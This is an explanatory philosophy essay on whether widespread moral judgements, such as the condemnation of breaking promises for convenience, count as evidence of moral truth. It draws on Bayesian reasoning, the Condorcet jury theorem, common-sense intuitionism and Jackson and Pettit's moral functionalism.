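# Ordinary Moral Practice as Evidence of Moral Truth

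## What it means to treat moral practice as evidence

Nearly everyone condemns a person who breaks a promise just because keeping it has become inconvenient. Many people would take this as evidence that doing so really is wrong. They are inferring what is wrong from what people condemn, and philosophers disagree about when, if ever, such an inference is sound. The disagreement belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean, whether any are true, and how anyone could know.

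The step from "everyone condemns it" to "it is wrong" fails as a strict deduction. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume pointed out that no conclusion about what ought to be the case follows from premises that only describe what is the case, and "everyone condemns it" is such a description. Adding the premise "whatever everyone condemns is wrong" would make the argument valid, but that premise is itself a moral claim, and most people would reject it as soon as they thought of a society other than their own. Still, evidence can support a conclusion without proving it. *Consensus Gentium* (Kelly 2011), a paper on whether widespread belief in God is evidence that God exists, describes a householder who thinks the recycling collection is tomorrow and then sees that all the neighbours have already put their bins out. He should change his mind, even though the neighbours could all be mistaken.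 So the useful question about promises is whether the general condemnation of breaking them is evidence in this weaker sense, and how strong it is.

Ordinary moral practice is what people in a society judge right and wrong, how they use moral words, and how they praise, blame and excuse. It includes distinctions people draw without stating them. For example, someone who forgives a friend for missing dinner to care for a sick child, but not for accepting a better invitation, is drawing a distinction about promises that she may never have put into words. Moral truth is the correctness of a moral claim. This definition leaves open whether that correctness depends in any way on human attitudes.

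Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true and that their truth does not depend on what anyone thinks of them. Clarke-Doane (2015), in *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, defines realism about any subject in roughly this way. Some philosophers use the word more loosely. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), Geoff Sayre-McCord says a realist is anyone who thinks that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them do so accurately. He does not require the facts to be independent of human thought. The stricter sense creates a problem for the promise argument, because if moral facts do not depend on human attitudes, we need to explain why human attitudes would match them.

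Relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of some society or person, so an act can be wrong by one set of standards and acceptable by another. Error theorists hold that moral claims are meant to state facts but are all false, because no such facts exist.

A simple relativist can accept the argument about promises almost automatically. If wrongness just is conflict with the rules a society has adopted, finding out what a society condemns is like looking up what its laws forbid. Glaucon, a character in Plato's *Republic*, proposes something of this sort when he describes justice as an arrangement people make for their mutual advantage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics*, such accounts are attractive because they make moral facts no more puzzling than facts about what is legal or polite. One objection is that people criticise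 conventions on moral grounds. A convention seems to give a person reason to comply only if it is itself just or reasonable, and this appeals to a standard outside the convention. Defenders of conventionalism have replies, so the objection isn't decisive. But anyone who thinks a whole society's norms can be mistaken needs its practice to be evidence of something other than the practice itself.

### When a shared judgement counts as evidence

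A shared judgement supports a moral claim only if people would be less likely to make that judgement were the claim false. This applies to morality an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* describes as central to the probabilistic theory of rational belief: data confirm a hypothesis when its truth makes the data probable. Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence* measures the strength of this support with the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true divided by their probability if it is false. Multiplying the odds one gave the claim beforehand by this factor gives the odds one should give it afterwards.

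Suppose someone gives even odds that breaking promises for convenience is wrong, setting aside for now the possibility that no moral claims are true. She thinks there is a 90% chance that nearly everyone would condemn it if it were wrong, and a 30% chance that nearly everyone would condemn it if it were not. The Bayes factor is 90/30, or 3, so when she learns that nearly everyone does condemn it, she should move from odds of 1:1 to 3:1, or 75% confidence. Now suppose she comes to believe that parents and schools would drill children to condemn promise-breaking whether or not it was wrong, because trade depends on people keeping their word. The 30% rises to 90%, the Bayes factor falls to 1, and her confidence returns to 50%, because the widespread condemnation is no longer evidence either way.

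Agreement about arithmetic is evidence, even though the truths of arithmetic could not have been false. In an example of Kelly's, ten people work on a non-trivial calculation and all arrive at 138. A bystander who hasn't seen the problem will typically be justified in believing that the answer is 138. The probabilities measure the bystander's uncertainty. The same reasoning answers the objection that "were the claim false" makes no sense for basic moral claims. If breaking promises for convenience is wrong, it is presumably not wrong by accident, and it is hard to imagine a world just like this one in which it is fine. But people are at least as uncertain about morality as about arithmetic, so agreement can be evidence in both.

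Kelly then changes the story so that only one person did the calculation and the others copied from him, directly or indirectly. The group's agreement is now worth no more than one person's answer. This matters for morality because people learn most of their moral views from parents, teachers and neighbours. In a comment on Chappell, in *Ethical Evidence, Ethical Experience, and Shamelessness*, Tom Hurka notes that what feels like an intuition of moral truth may only repeat something common in one's community. A million people who condemn promise-breaking could therefore be closer to the copyists than to ten people who calculated separately. They probably aren't pure copyists, because most of them have also relied on a promise and been let down, so they have some experience of their own of what is bad about breaking one. How much of the agreement comes from each source is an empirical question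 that can't be answered by counting the people who agree.

Kelly's general rule is that agreement justifies belief in a claim only if the truth of the claim is part of the best explanation of the agreement. This fits the numerical example, where an explanation that works equally well whether or not the claim is true raises the 30% to 90%. Philosophers use the term "debunking explanation" for an account of why people hold a belief that doesn't require the belief to be true. Such an account can weaken the evidence before anyone has shown it to be correct, because a plausible rival makes the original explanation less likely. It can also apply to beliefs that people hold reasonably. Kelly imagines a man who frames his butler so skilfully that the entire public reasonably believes the butler guilty, though the man himself should give their belief no weight.

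John Stuart Mill called other people's opinions "second-hand evidence" that should only prompt a thinker to look for the grounds behind them. Kelly replies that Mill underrates this evidence. Even someone who has all the grounds in front of her can misjudge them, and the fact that others weighed the same grounds differently is evidence about whether she has misjudged them. If she has just read a clever argument that promises don't bind anyone, the reaction of everyone around her gives her a reason to go back and check the argument. That seems right, and it gives common judgement some standing even among people who do their own moral thinking, without making it decisive.

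Moral claims also tend to have less content the more widely people accept them. Nearly everyone accepts that murder is wrong, but "murder" already means roughly "wrongful killing", and people disagree about which killings qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on metaethics concludes from cases like this that any moral claim that plausibly commands universal assent has too little content to settle which of two competing sets of moral judgements is better justified. The judgement that it is wrong to break promises for convenience has more content, though it still leaves open what counts as mere convenience.

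### Three roles that practice can play

The discussion so far has treated moral practice as an indicator of a truth that exists independently of it, much as a thermometer reading indicates the temperature. Practice can also help determine what moral words mean, and so which moral claims are true. Or it can be the necessary starting point for inquiry, though any particular judgement may later be rejected. The differences between these roles are clearest when the practice is bad, as in an imagined society where everyone approves of slavery.

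If practice is an indicator of moral truth, a whole society can be wrong, and its unanimity may count for very little. Slaveholders profit from slavery and would be likely to approve of it whether or not it was permissible, so the Bayes factor for their approval is close to 1. Chappell argues that, other things being equal, the testimony of the enslaved about whether slavery harmed them overrides that of owners and drivers. A supposed consensus that excludes the enslaved therefore omits the best-placed witnesses. Even if the enslaved express approval, this can be explained without assuming that slavery is justified. Chappell mentions that they may be too broken to speak about their own condition, or may have come to identify with their captors.

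If moral practice is only an indicator of moral truth, it can be mistaken, as most people want to say it was about slavery. But while we can check a doubtful thermometer against another instrument, we have no way to learn moral truth without using moral judgement. Even the decision to distrust slaveholders and trust the enslaved draws on moral and psychological views whose source can be questioned. Anyone who treats practice as an indicator therefore has to explain which parts of it are reliable and how we can tell.

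If moral practice gives moral words their meaning, the link between practice and truth is much less mysterious. Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, argue that moral words get their meanings from their place in a network of shared beliefs, which they call folk morality. Parents teach a child the word "wrong" by pointing to examples, showing the child how to reason about them, and making clear what reaction they call for. If the word gets its meaning this way, competent speakers could hardly be mistaken about everything at once, because a word they applied to entirely different things would mean something else.

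Jackson and Pettit grant that parts of existing folk morality may be inconsistent or may embody attitudes that people ought to discard. They suggest tying the meaning of moral words to mature folk morality, the network on which people would converge after debate and criticism. On a cruder version of this idea, if people in a slave society confidently called slavery "permissible", it would be permissible in the only sense of the word they have. On Jackson and Pettit's version, their current approval isn't enough. The slaveholders presumably also believe that inflicting suffering is bad, and that belief, followed through, counts heavily against slavery. But if their approval would survive any amount of debate, their word "permissible" would truly apply to slavery, and it would differ in meaning from the word used by people whose mature morality rules slavery out. Part of the disagreement between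 the two groups would then be merely verbal. Jackson and Pettit don't discuss this case, but they accept that some moral disagreements may turn out to be verbal, and they count this as a drawback.

People who treat practice as a starting point claim less for it. Sayre-McCord, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a realist defence of this approach that compares ethics with science. Inquirers tentatively accept particular judgements, look for general principles that would explain them, and then use those principles to decide which judgements to keep. They become suspicious of a judgement that no well-supported principle can explain, as scientists would of a stray observation. Reflective equilibrium is the best-known method of this kind. In the slave society, people would weigh their approval of slavery against everything else they believe, without giving it special protection.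 If they also think that nobody should suffer for an accident of birth, they may well reject slavery to resolve the conflict. But if their religion, law and theory of human nature have all developed around slavery, they may find very little that conflicts with it.

The same person can reasonably assign different roles to different parts of moral practice, but it is a mistake to shift between those roles partway through an argument. People may need to agree on many clear cases to share the word "wrong" at all, but it doesn't follow that their judgement about a disputed case reliably indicates the moral truth. Similarly, speakers can agree on what makes a substance poisonous and still be badly mistaken about a particular mushroom.

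### Particular moral truths, and whether there are any

Moral practice could be taken as evidence that a particular moral claim is true or that there are moral truths at all, and these two conclusions are easy to confuse. Complete agreement among astrologers on what it means to be born under Saturn would be excellent evidence of what astrology teaches, but no evidence that the planets shape anyone's character. Error theorists view morality similarly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on metaethics compares their position to that of an atheist listening to believers discuss God's will.

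Suppose the undecided person in the earlier example now takes seriously error theory, the view that there are no moral truths. Before considering what people condemn, she gives 40% to the view that breaking promises for convenience is wrong, 40% to the view that it is acceptable, and 20% to error theory. She keeps her original estimates that general condemnation would be 90% likely on the first view and 30% likely on the second. She also puts it at 90% on error theory, because groups whose members keep their word do better, and she thinks this would lead people to condemn promise-breaking even if nothing were wrong. When she learns that nearly everyone condemns it, she should become more confident both that it is wrong, from 40% to about 55%, and that there are no moral truths, from 20% to about 27%. Only her confidence that it is acceptable should fall, from 40% to about 18%. A realist would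 dispute the 90% estimate for error theory, and much of the argument between realists and their critics is in effect about how likely general condemnation would be if there were no moral truths.

A theory of what moral words mean leaves open whether there are moral truths in the same way. Jackson and Pettit say their own account isn't "as such" a form of realism, because it specifies what a property would have to be like to count as rightness but not whether any action has such a property. They think some actions do, mainly because moral language is so useful for settling conflicts between people that it would be strange if its terms picked out nothing. Here they rely on the usefulness of moral practice rather than on the agreement that supports the claim about promises.

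Someone can be confident that there are moral truths and still think practice is a poor guide to them. In the *Republic*, Socrates answers Glaucon by treating justice as an eternal standard against which people can judge any human convention. On that view, a whole city might be badly wrong about justice.

Much of the disagreement about arguments like the one from promises is about reliability and correction. Reliability is how often people's ordinary moral judgements are right, and on which subjects. Someone can trust common opinion without much further checking if they think these judgements are usually right, but not if they think the judgements mostly reflect upbringing and self-interest. Correction concerns whether people who examine the morality they inherited tend to find its mistakes or preserve them. They might preserve them because the judgements they use to test a norm came from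 the same upbringing as the norm. A fairly unreliable practice might still be a good place to start if reflection corrects it. But if reflection mostly preserves what it starts from, the slave society could think about slavery for a very long time and still support it, with better arguments than before.

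## The view that people are mostly right about morality

Someone who thinks ordinary moral judgement is usually right has a short argument from what people condemn to what is wrong:

1. People generally get morality right.
2. People generally judge that breaking a promise for convenience is wrong.
3. So breaking a promise for convenience is probably wrong.

The first line is the reliability premise. It carries most of the weight, since few people would dispute the second.

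Suppose people answer 90% of yes-or-no moral questions correctly, whether the correct answer is yes or no. Their verdict then has a Bayes factor of 90/10, or 9. If they judge that breaking promises for convenience is wrong, someone who began at even odds should become 90% confident that it is. Someone who began at 20 to 1 against, perhaps because she had accepted a philosophical argument that promises aren't binding, should become only about 31% confident.

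The word "generally" causes a problem, though. Most of the moral judgements people make are so easy that they barely notice them, such as that one shouldn't eat a colleague's lunch. If a person made 1,000 moral judgements and got 950 right, the 50 mistakes could include everything she thinks about war, abortion, eating animals and what the rich owe the poor. Her overall record would not show whether we should trust her on those subjects. *The “unreliability” of epistemic intuitions*, a paper about judgements of what people know, draws a similar distinction. It grants that intuitions are probably right more often than wrong, but takes the dispute to be about whether they are trustworthy, which is a more demanding standard. So the three-line argument works only if the claim it is used to support resembles the ones people usually get right.

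### The common-sense tradition

Aristotle relies on reputable opinions, which he defines in the *Topics* as those that everyone, most people, or the wise accept. When he discusses weakness of will in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he collects the reputable opinions about it and works through their conflicts. He considers the task complete once he has resolved the difficulties and kept most of the opinions, or at least the weightiest. Later in the same work he says that what everyone believes is so, and that anyone who attacks such a belief is unlikely to offer something more convincing. His reason, from the *Rhetoric*, is that human beings have enough natural aptitude for truth that they usually reach it.

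Slavery is a hard case for this method. Aristotle reports in the *Politics* that some people thought slavery contrary to nature and therefore unjust, but he still concluded that some people are slaves by nature. Collecting reputable opinions doesn't help much if the collector then gives the most weight to the wrong ones.

In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), the Scottish common-sense philosopher Thomas Reid asks why he should trust reason more than perception, when both "came out of the same shop". In *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), he extends the point to conscience, arguing that we have as much reason to rely on its clear and unbiased judgments about what we ought to do as to rely on our eyes about colours and shapes. Reid believed that God gave us these faculties, and a reader who doesn't share his theology loses that assurance that they are reliable. But if she trusts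 her eyes without first proving them reliable, she still needs some reason to treat her conscience differently. Reid's argument covers only unbiased judgments, which excludes a slaveholder's judgments about slavery.

In *A Defence of Common Sense* (1925), G. E. Moore listed truisms, such as that he had a body and that the earth had existed for many years, and held that he was more certain of them than of any philosophical premise that would overturn them. None of his truisms was moral, but other philosophers have applied the same reasoning to morality. Error theorists, who argue that nothing is wrong, rely on claims about the meaning of moral words and about what sorts of facts exist. Most people are far less sure of those claims than they are that it is wrong to torture a child for fun, so it seems reasonable for them to reject one of the claims. This argument doesn't depend on moral judgement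 as a whole having a good track record. However, it protects only the judgements of which people are most confident, and a slaveholder may be very confident that slavery is permissible.

W. D. Ross gave the view its most influential modern statement in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He wrote that "the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics", and compared them to the sense perceptions that natural science depends on. Scientists dismiss a perception as illusory only when it conflicts with more accurate ones, and in the same way Ross would give up a conviction only when it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection. He trusted these convictions because he saw them as the product of many generations of moral thinking.

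Ross used the data to test theories, including the theory that we must always produce the most good. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else. The theory implies that we should break the promise. Ross denied that we would think this our duty, and he counted the denial as evidence against the theory. The test succeeds only if our conviction is accurate even when the difference is so small. Although people have plenty of experience with promises, they have very little with cases where the alternative is better by a tenth of one per cent.

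His restriction to thoughtful and well-educated people makes the reliability premise easier to believe, but it weakens the connection with ordinary practice. It also requires someone to decide who qualifies. In Britain in 1930, the well-educated were a small and mostly comfortable group, so they had a personal stake in questions such as what the rich owe the poor.

Henry Sidgwick tested common-sense morality in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought a moral principle could count as self-evident only if its terms were clear and precise, its self-evidence survived careful reflection, it was consistent with other such principles, and competent judges agreed on it. He then tried to state the ordinary rules precisely enough to qualify. Nearly everyone agrees that we should keep promises, but people who accept this rule give different answers, or none, when asked whether a promise binds if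 it was obtained by fraud, if circumstances have since changed completely, or if keeping it would now harm the person it was made to. Sidgwick concluded that common-sense morality may be adequate for ordinary people in ordinary circumstances, but that philosophers can't turn it into an exact system without exposing its gaps and conflicts.

Ross later partly answered this criticism. He treated the duty to keep promises as a real consideration that other duties can outweigh, so an exception no longer contradicts the rule. But he offered no general method for weighing duties against each other, so people who agree on the duties can still disagree about what to do. Sidgwick's criticism does little to weaken the claim that breaking promises for mere convenience is wrong, because people agree about that case as well as the rule. It is a much more serious problem for any attempt to settle a hard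 case by appeal to what everyone accepts.

### Moral intuition as a social practice

Ross belongs to a tradition called moral intuitionism, which holds that we can know at least some basic moral principles by intuition. Bedke's *Moral Intuition* gives the example of a doctor with one dose of a drug. One patient needs the whole dose to survive, and five others each need a fifth of it. If it seems to you that the doctor may save the five, before you have worked out why, that seeming is an intuition. You might base a belief on it, but you can also reject it, as you might reject the appearance that a stick in water is bent.

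Some intuitionists trust such seemings because they think basic moral principles are self-evident, and others because they think we may trust how things seem until we have a reason not to. In *Moral Intuitionism and Disagreement*, Besong points out a problem for accounts on which only the felt character of a seeming matters. In an ordinary moral dispute, both people may have equally compelling seemings, and on these accounts that would seriously undermine either person's claim to know.

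John Bengson, Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau look for support outside the individual. In *Trusting Moral Intuitions* (2020), they argue that moral intuitions are trustworthy because they come from a cognitive practice in good working order. By "trustworthy" they mean that a person is warranted in relying on them in her thinking. They don't define a cognitive practice, but their examples include perception, memory, arithmetic and science, which produce outputs such as perceptual experiences, memories and sums. The moral intuition practice is the one that produces moral intuitions.

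Backes, Eklund and Michaelson, in *Should Moral Intuitionism Go Social?*, set out the six conditions that together are enough to put a practice in good working order, though none is strictly required:

- Members of the community take part in it widely and over a long time.
- Taking part is to some extent second nature, and perhaps impossible to avoid.
- Serious and competent participants have sophisticated ways of checking its outputs, and readily use them.
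- It helps those participants succeed, or apparently succeed, in practical and theoretical projects.
- Its outputs are free of massive, systematic inconsistency and support one another.
- Its outputs fit in the same way with those of a wide range of other practices in working order.

Moral intuition plainly meets the conditions about participation and habit. For checking, Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau suggest comparing intuitions with one another and with other people's, looking for absurd or repugnant implications, and making sure that the person is in a fit state to judge. They also suggest reflecting on moral exemplars, trying out different ways of living, and examining moral concepts. Suppose it seems fine to you to skip a dull dinner you promised to attend. You can ask whether you would accept the same excuse from a friend, whether you are just tired, and what the most dependable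 person you know would do. As for success, they argue that good moral intuitions help people develop sound characters, sustain loving relationships and earn trust, and that normative ethics could hardly advance without them.

Defenders of this view answer the worry about moral disagreement by comparing moral judgment to perception. People with good colour vision sometimes disagree about a thing's colour, but the disagreement is limited, and they can often settle it by looking again in better light. A practice can therefore work well even though some of the judgments it produces conflict.

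Backes and colleagues first question whether the social conditions matter. They imagine Albert, who has a reliable new method for telling strains of coronavirus apart. He has shared it only with his laboratory, where everyone still has to follow a checklist. The method is neither widespread nor second nature, but that doesn't seem to make it any worse. People might even make more mistakes once they stopped using the checklist.

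Their more serious objection is that the remaining conditions don't connect moral intuitions to the truth. A set of moral views can be both consistent and monstrous. An astrologer can be sober, well rested and guided by the example of the most admired astrologers without getting any better at predicting the future. Loving relationships and mutual trust are real achievements, but people may not need true moral beliefs to have them. Progress in ethics might only be a matter of working out which views fit together. Assuming that it also brings us closer to the truth begs the question against anyone who doubts moral intuition.

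The astrology comparison is weaker than it looks, because Bengson and his co-authors require a practice to meet all their conditions together. Astrology may have exemplars and methods of reflection, but its predictions fail and it fits badly with astronomy, so it doesn't meet the conditions about success and agreement with other practices. A better objection is that moral intuition meets the agreement condition too easily. Few findings in physics or history could contradict the bare claim that promise-breaking is wrong, so its consistency with them does little to support it.

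Backes and colleagues also doubt that there is a separate practice of moral intuition. The other examples are mostly ways of finding things out, such as perception, or subjects, such as arithmetic, while this one combines a method with a subject. If we assess intuition in general, we have to count the good deal of mistaken physics and biology it has produced. If we assess moral thinking in general, we have to include beliefs and arguments, and trusting those doesn't establish that intuitions deserve trust. Someone who said that only colour perception was trustworthy would need to explain why, and Backes and colleagues think defenders of moral intuition need to give a similar explanation.

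Finally, they use the comparison with perception against the view. In 2015 huge numbers of people disagreed about the colours of a dress in a photograph, and looking again didn't settle the matter. Human colour vision evolved for daylight and the range of colours found in nature, and it is less consistent outside those conditions. Moral thinking may have similar limits. People probably developed their ideas of responsibility when most harms were direct and easy to see. Their intuitions diverge on whether it is wrong to take one more holiday flight, which is very unlikely to make a difference by itself. The point seems right, but it hardly affects the example of promises, because a broken promise between two people who know each other is close to the conditions in which moral intuition should work best.

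In *Socially Conscious Moral Intuitionism* (2023), Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau replied that social factors do improve the standing of moral intuitions. They also argued that the practice is reliable and that it exists as a distinct practice. There is a reasonable case for the claim about social factors. Albert's method is reliable by stipulation, but an outsider who doesn't know that would have better grounds for relying on it if many people had used it for years with every chance to notice its failures. This helps only if the people who notice failures can make themselves heard, as enslaved people usually could not.

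The same three philosophers' later book, *The Moral Universe* (2024), instead develops a theory of what moral facts are like. They say that their aim isn't to rebut objections, and they leave other dimensions of morality to a companion volume, *Grasping Morality*. Bengson lists that volume as in progress and describes its subject as morality's epistemic and practical dimensions, so the fullest answer to the question about truth may still be to come. *The Moral Universe* makes that question more pressing, because it defends a moral reality "not of our own creation". It also suggests where an answer might start, since it treats some moral truisms, or "fixed points", as conceptual truths.

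### What numbers add

Wide participation might matter for a different reason, which is that a group can be more accurate than its members. Aristotle suggests this in the *Politics*, where he compares the judgement of the many to a feast to which everyone brings a dish. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, put the idea into exact form in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each judge has the same probability $p$ of choosing the correct answer, and the judges' errors are independent, so that one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. For an odd number of judges $n$, the probability that the majority is right is

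$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Suppose three judges are each independently right with probability $p = 0.6$. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, a little more often than any one judge. The gain becomes large with more judges if $p$ is above one half, but adding judges makes the majority worse if $p$ is below one half.

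Now suppose the judges share one source of error, such as an upbringing that misleads all of them on the same questions. It has no effect on three quarters of questions, and each judge is right about those 70% of the time. It makes everyone less accurate on the remaining quarter, where each judge is right only 30% of the time. An individual's average accuracy is still 60% (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). The table gives the chance that the majority is right.

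| Number of judges | Independent, 60% accurate | Independent, 40% accurate | 60% accurate on average, one shared source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% | 71.1% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% | 75.0% |

The majority of 101 mediocre judges is almost certain to be right if their errors are independent, but it is right 75% of the time if they have the shared source of error. A million judges would do no better in the second case, because the majority already gets almost every unaffected question right and almost every affected question wrong. No one can tell from the vote alone which questions are affected.

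Copying limits the gain in a similar way. If 99 people take their moral views from 11 independent teachers, nine people to each teacher, the majority of the 99 is right exactly as often as the majority of the teachers, which is 75.3% of the time if each teacher is 60% accurate. To judge how much weight a consensus deserves, we should therefore try to count its independent sources. If two societies came to condemn promise-breaking without any contact, their agreement may be better evidence than the agreement of two million people who grew up in the same society.

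Near-unanimity also complicates the argument from numbers. If 101 independent judges were each 60% accurate, we would expect about 61 to be right and 40 to be wrong. The chance that all 101 would be right is about 4 in 10²³. But nearly everyone condemns breaking promises for convenience, so people must either be far more accurate than 60% on this question or share something that pushes them towards the same answer. Shared experience of broken promises would support the judgement, but shared training might not.

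When people split 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, at most 60% of them can be right, whatever the answer is. Killoren's *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement* (2010) notes that philosophers have argued since antiquity about how much such disagreement should trouble those who rely on intuitions. Disagreement should at least make them hesitate to apply a high overall accuracy figure to a question that divides people.

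### The circularity charge

Condorcet's theorem assumes a level of accuracy for each judge, so a defender of the reliability premise still needs a reason to think that this level is above one half. Accuracy is usually measured by comparing people's answers with the correct ones, but any list of correct moral answers would itself depend on people's moral judgements. William Alston, an American philosopher who wrote about this problem in the 1980s and 1990s, called an argument epistemically circular if it supports the reliability of a source by relying on that same source. Reid also saw this danger, and remarked that it would be ridiculous to settle doubts about a man's honesty by taking his own word for it.

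Perception and memory face the same charge of circularity. An optician has to look at the chart to test a patient's eyesight. Someone who checks her memory of last Tuesday against her diary relies on memory to recognise the diary as hers and to know what its words mean. Nobody can test how well perception and memory work without using either. If circularity were enough to discredit a source, it would discredit both of them, along with every argument against moral judgement that relies on observing what people believe. Circularity alone therefore can't discredit moral judgement, and Reid's demand for consistency is justified on this point.

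Checking a practice by its own methods is circular, but it can still reveal errors. People have used perception to discover that a straight stick looks bent in water, and they have used some moral judgements to reject others, including the approval of slavery. A practice that passes such checks has therefore passed a test it could have failed, though a slaveholder with consistent enough views would pass too.

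The parallel fails because moral judgements face less demanding checks than perception does. Someone who sees a step and puts her foot down will either find the step or stumble, whatever she expects. Sight and touch also detect the same object through different physical processes, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they always agreed and were both wrong. Moral judgement has no obvious equivalent of stumbling. A person who breaks promises may lose her friends, but that would happen if they believed she had acted wrongly, whether or not she had. Backes and colleagues make a related contrast with science, where our ability to control the environment in fine detail gives us some reason to think a theory is accurate.

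We can also use perception to explain why perception works. People have worked out by looking and measuring how light travels from an object to the eye and why certain conditions produce illusions. This explanation is circular, but it is detailed, and the investigation could have shown that perception is unreliable. There is no generally accepted account like this of how moral facts could shape people's intuitions if those facts don't depend on human attitudes. The gap is more worrying because some evolutionary explanations of moral belief don't mention moral facts at all. It is smaller if moral truth depends in some way on what people value.

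Past events leave traces, so memory is less like morality than it might seem, even though nobody can go back and inspect the past. A wedding leaves photographs, receipts and the guests' separate memories, and we can explain how the wedding produced each of them. Arithmetic may be a better comparison, since numbers don't leave traces or cause beliefs either. But people who do the same long calculation separately usually get the same result, and when they don't, they can go through the steps together and find the mistake. Checking the steps doesn't settle Sidgwick's questions about promises. Two careful people can agree on every fact about a promise obtained by fraud, go through each other's reasoning, and still disagree about whether it binds.

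Experiments can provide evidence against the premise that moral judgement is reliable much more easily than evidence for it. Suppose people answer the same moral question in two wordings that differ in nothing relevant, and a fifth of them give opposite answers. One answer in each conflicting pair must be wrong, so at least 10% of all the answers are wrong, and accuracy can't exceed 90%. We can work this out without knowing which answers are correct. Perfectly consistent answers, though, would be compatible with any level of accuracy, including zero.

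Some intuitionists accept this and try to sort the better intuitions from the worse. Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, argues that sceptical challenges can help identify intuitions that personal interest and emotion are likely to have distorted. He finds that abstract, formal intuitions about value and obligation often hold up better than intuitions about concrete situations, and he expects the resulting ethics to differ greatly from common sense. So a philosopher can think that intuition gives us moral knowledge and still reject the reliability premise for ordinary moral judgement. May (2019), in *Defending optimistic rationalism*, is more hopeful about moral reasoning, but he describes his optimism as cautious and of the "glass half full" sort.

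We benefit when other people keep their promises, which gives us a motive to condemn them when they don't. We also benefit from excusing ourselves when we break our own. So when someone admits that she was wrong to break a promise, her admission is better evidence that breaking promises is wrong than her complaint about a neighbour who did the same, because she had a motive to excuse herself.

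## The view that moral language reveals moral truths

Some philosophers try to support the reliability premise by appealing to how people learn and use moral words. If everyone learned "wrong" from examples such as hitting and promise-breaking, it is hard to see how the word could apply to none of them. Similarly, someone who claimed that no greengrocer had ever sold a vegetable would be using "vegetable" in her own sense rather than reporting a discovery. On this view, how people use a word fixes its meaning, and the meaning and the facts together determine which cases the word covers.

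Philosophers in the 1950s called this the argument from paradigm cases. Antony Flew applied it to free will. People learn the phrase "of his own free will" from cases like a man marrying the woman he wants to marry, under no pressure, so Flew concluded that people do sometimes act of their own free will.

The argument fails for the word "witch". People in seventeenth-century Europe learned it partly from neighbours who pointed out particular women. None of those women was a witch, because the word also implied magical powers that nobody has. Error theorists think "wrong" likewise implies something that no act has, such as a demand that binds everyone whatever they want. So how much we can learn about right and wrong by studying moral words depends on whether "wrong" works more like "vegetable" or "witch".

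### Moral functionalism

Jackson and Pettit give the idea its most detailed form in their theory of moral functionalism. They divide the clauses of folk morality, the network of moral beliefs people now share, into three groups:

- Input clauses lead from ordinary descriptions to moral ones. Killing is typically wrong, and inflicting suffering is bad.
- Internal-role clauses connect moral descriptions with each other. For example, doing what is best is always permissible.
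- Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour. People who come to believe that they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

Jackson and Pettit's main evidence is the way people argue about moral theories. One example is utilitarianism, the theory that we should always do whatever produces the most happiness. Critics object that it would sometimes allow us to punish an innocent person, which conflicts with an input clause. They object that it never permits less than the best, however great the sacrifice, which is a complaint about internal roles. They also doubt that anyone could live up to a theory that gives no special weight to one's own concerns, which is a complaint about outputs. A survey could measure how popular utilitarianism is, but it couldn't settle whether the theory is true. Jackson and Pettit think that if utilitarians convincingly answered all these objections,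 they would have nothing left to prove, because the clauses give moral words their meaning, so a theory that makes the clauses true identifies what those words are about.

Another possible explanation is that the clauses are our best evidence about what is right, rather than a definition of it. Similarly, a doctor whose diagnosis accounts for every symptom may have no further questions, even though the disease is distinct from its symptoms. But a doctor can often confirm a diagnosis with a blood test, which raises the question of what the equivalent test would be in ethics.

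The definition itself uses a technique from the philosophy of science. Suppose folk morality had only two moral terms, "wrong" for acts and "blameworthy" for people, and only five clauses:

1. Breaking a promise for convenience is wrong.
2. Hurting someone for fun is wrong.
3. Anyone who knowingly and freely does something wrong is blameworthy.
4. People who believe that an act is wrong tend to avoid it.
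5. People who believe that someone is blameworthy tend to criticise her.

Join these into one long sentence and call it $T(\text{wrong}, \text{blameworthy})$. Then replace "wrong" with $x$ and "blameworthy" with $y$ throughout, and claim only that some pair of properties fits:

$$\exists x\, \exists y\; T(x, y)$$

In words, there is some property that convenient promise-breaking and hurting for fun both have. People tend to avoid acts that they believe have it. There is also some property that belongs to anyone who knowingly and freely does such an act, and people tend to criticise those they believe have it. This is called a Ramsey sentence, after the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, and it contains no moral words. An act $a$ is then wrong if and only if

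$$\exists x\, \exists y\; [\,a \text{ has } x \;\wedge\; T(x, y)\,]$$

A person is blameworthy if she has the property in the $y$ position. The method defines "blameworthy" and "wrong" at the same time, through their places in the pattern, so it is not circular even though each term helps explain the other. David Lewis, who developed the method, compared it to a detective who works out that X, Y and Z must have committed a murder together, and only later finds out who they are.

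More than one property might fit the "wrong" position in the toy theory. One is hurting someone or breaking a promise to them. Another is leaving people less happy overall than they could have been, provided that convenient promise-breaking and hurting for fun always do this. In Ross's example, breaking a promise would do slightly more good than keeping it. The act has the first property but not the second, so whether it is wrong depends on which property is wrongness. Lewis's original version required exactly one set of properties to fit, so on that version the toy theory fails to define "wrong". The formula above would count the act as wrong if it had either property, which seems too broad. A sixth clause about cases like Ross's would settle the matter, but people disagree about what it should say, and the definition can't supply an answer that isn't already in the network.

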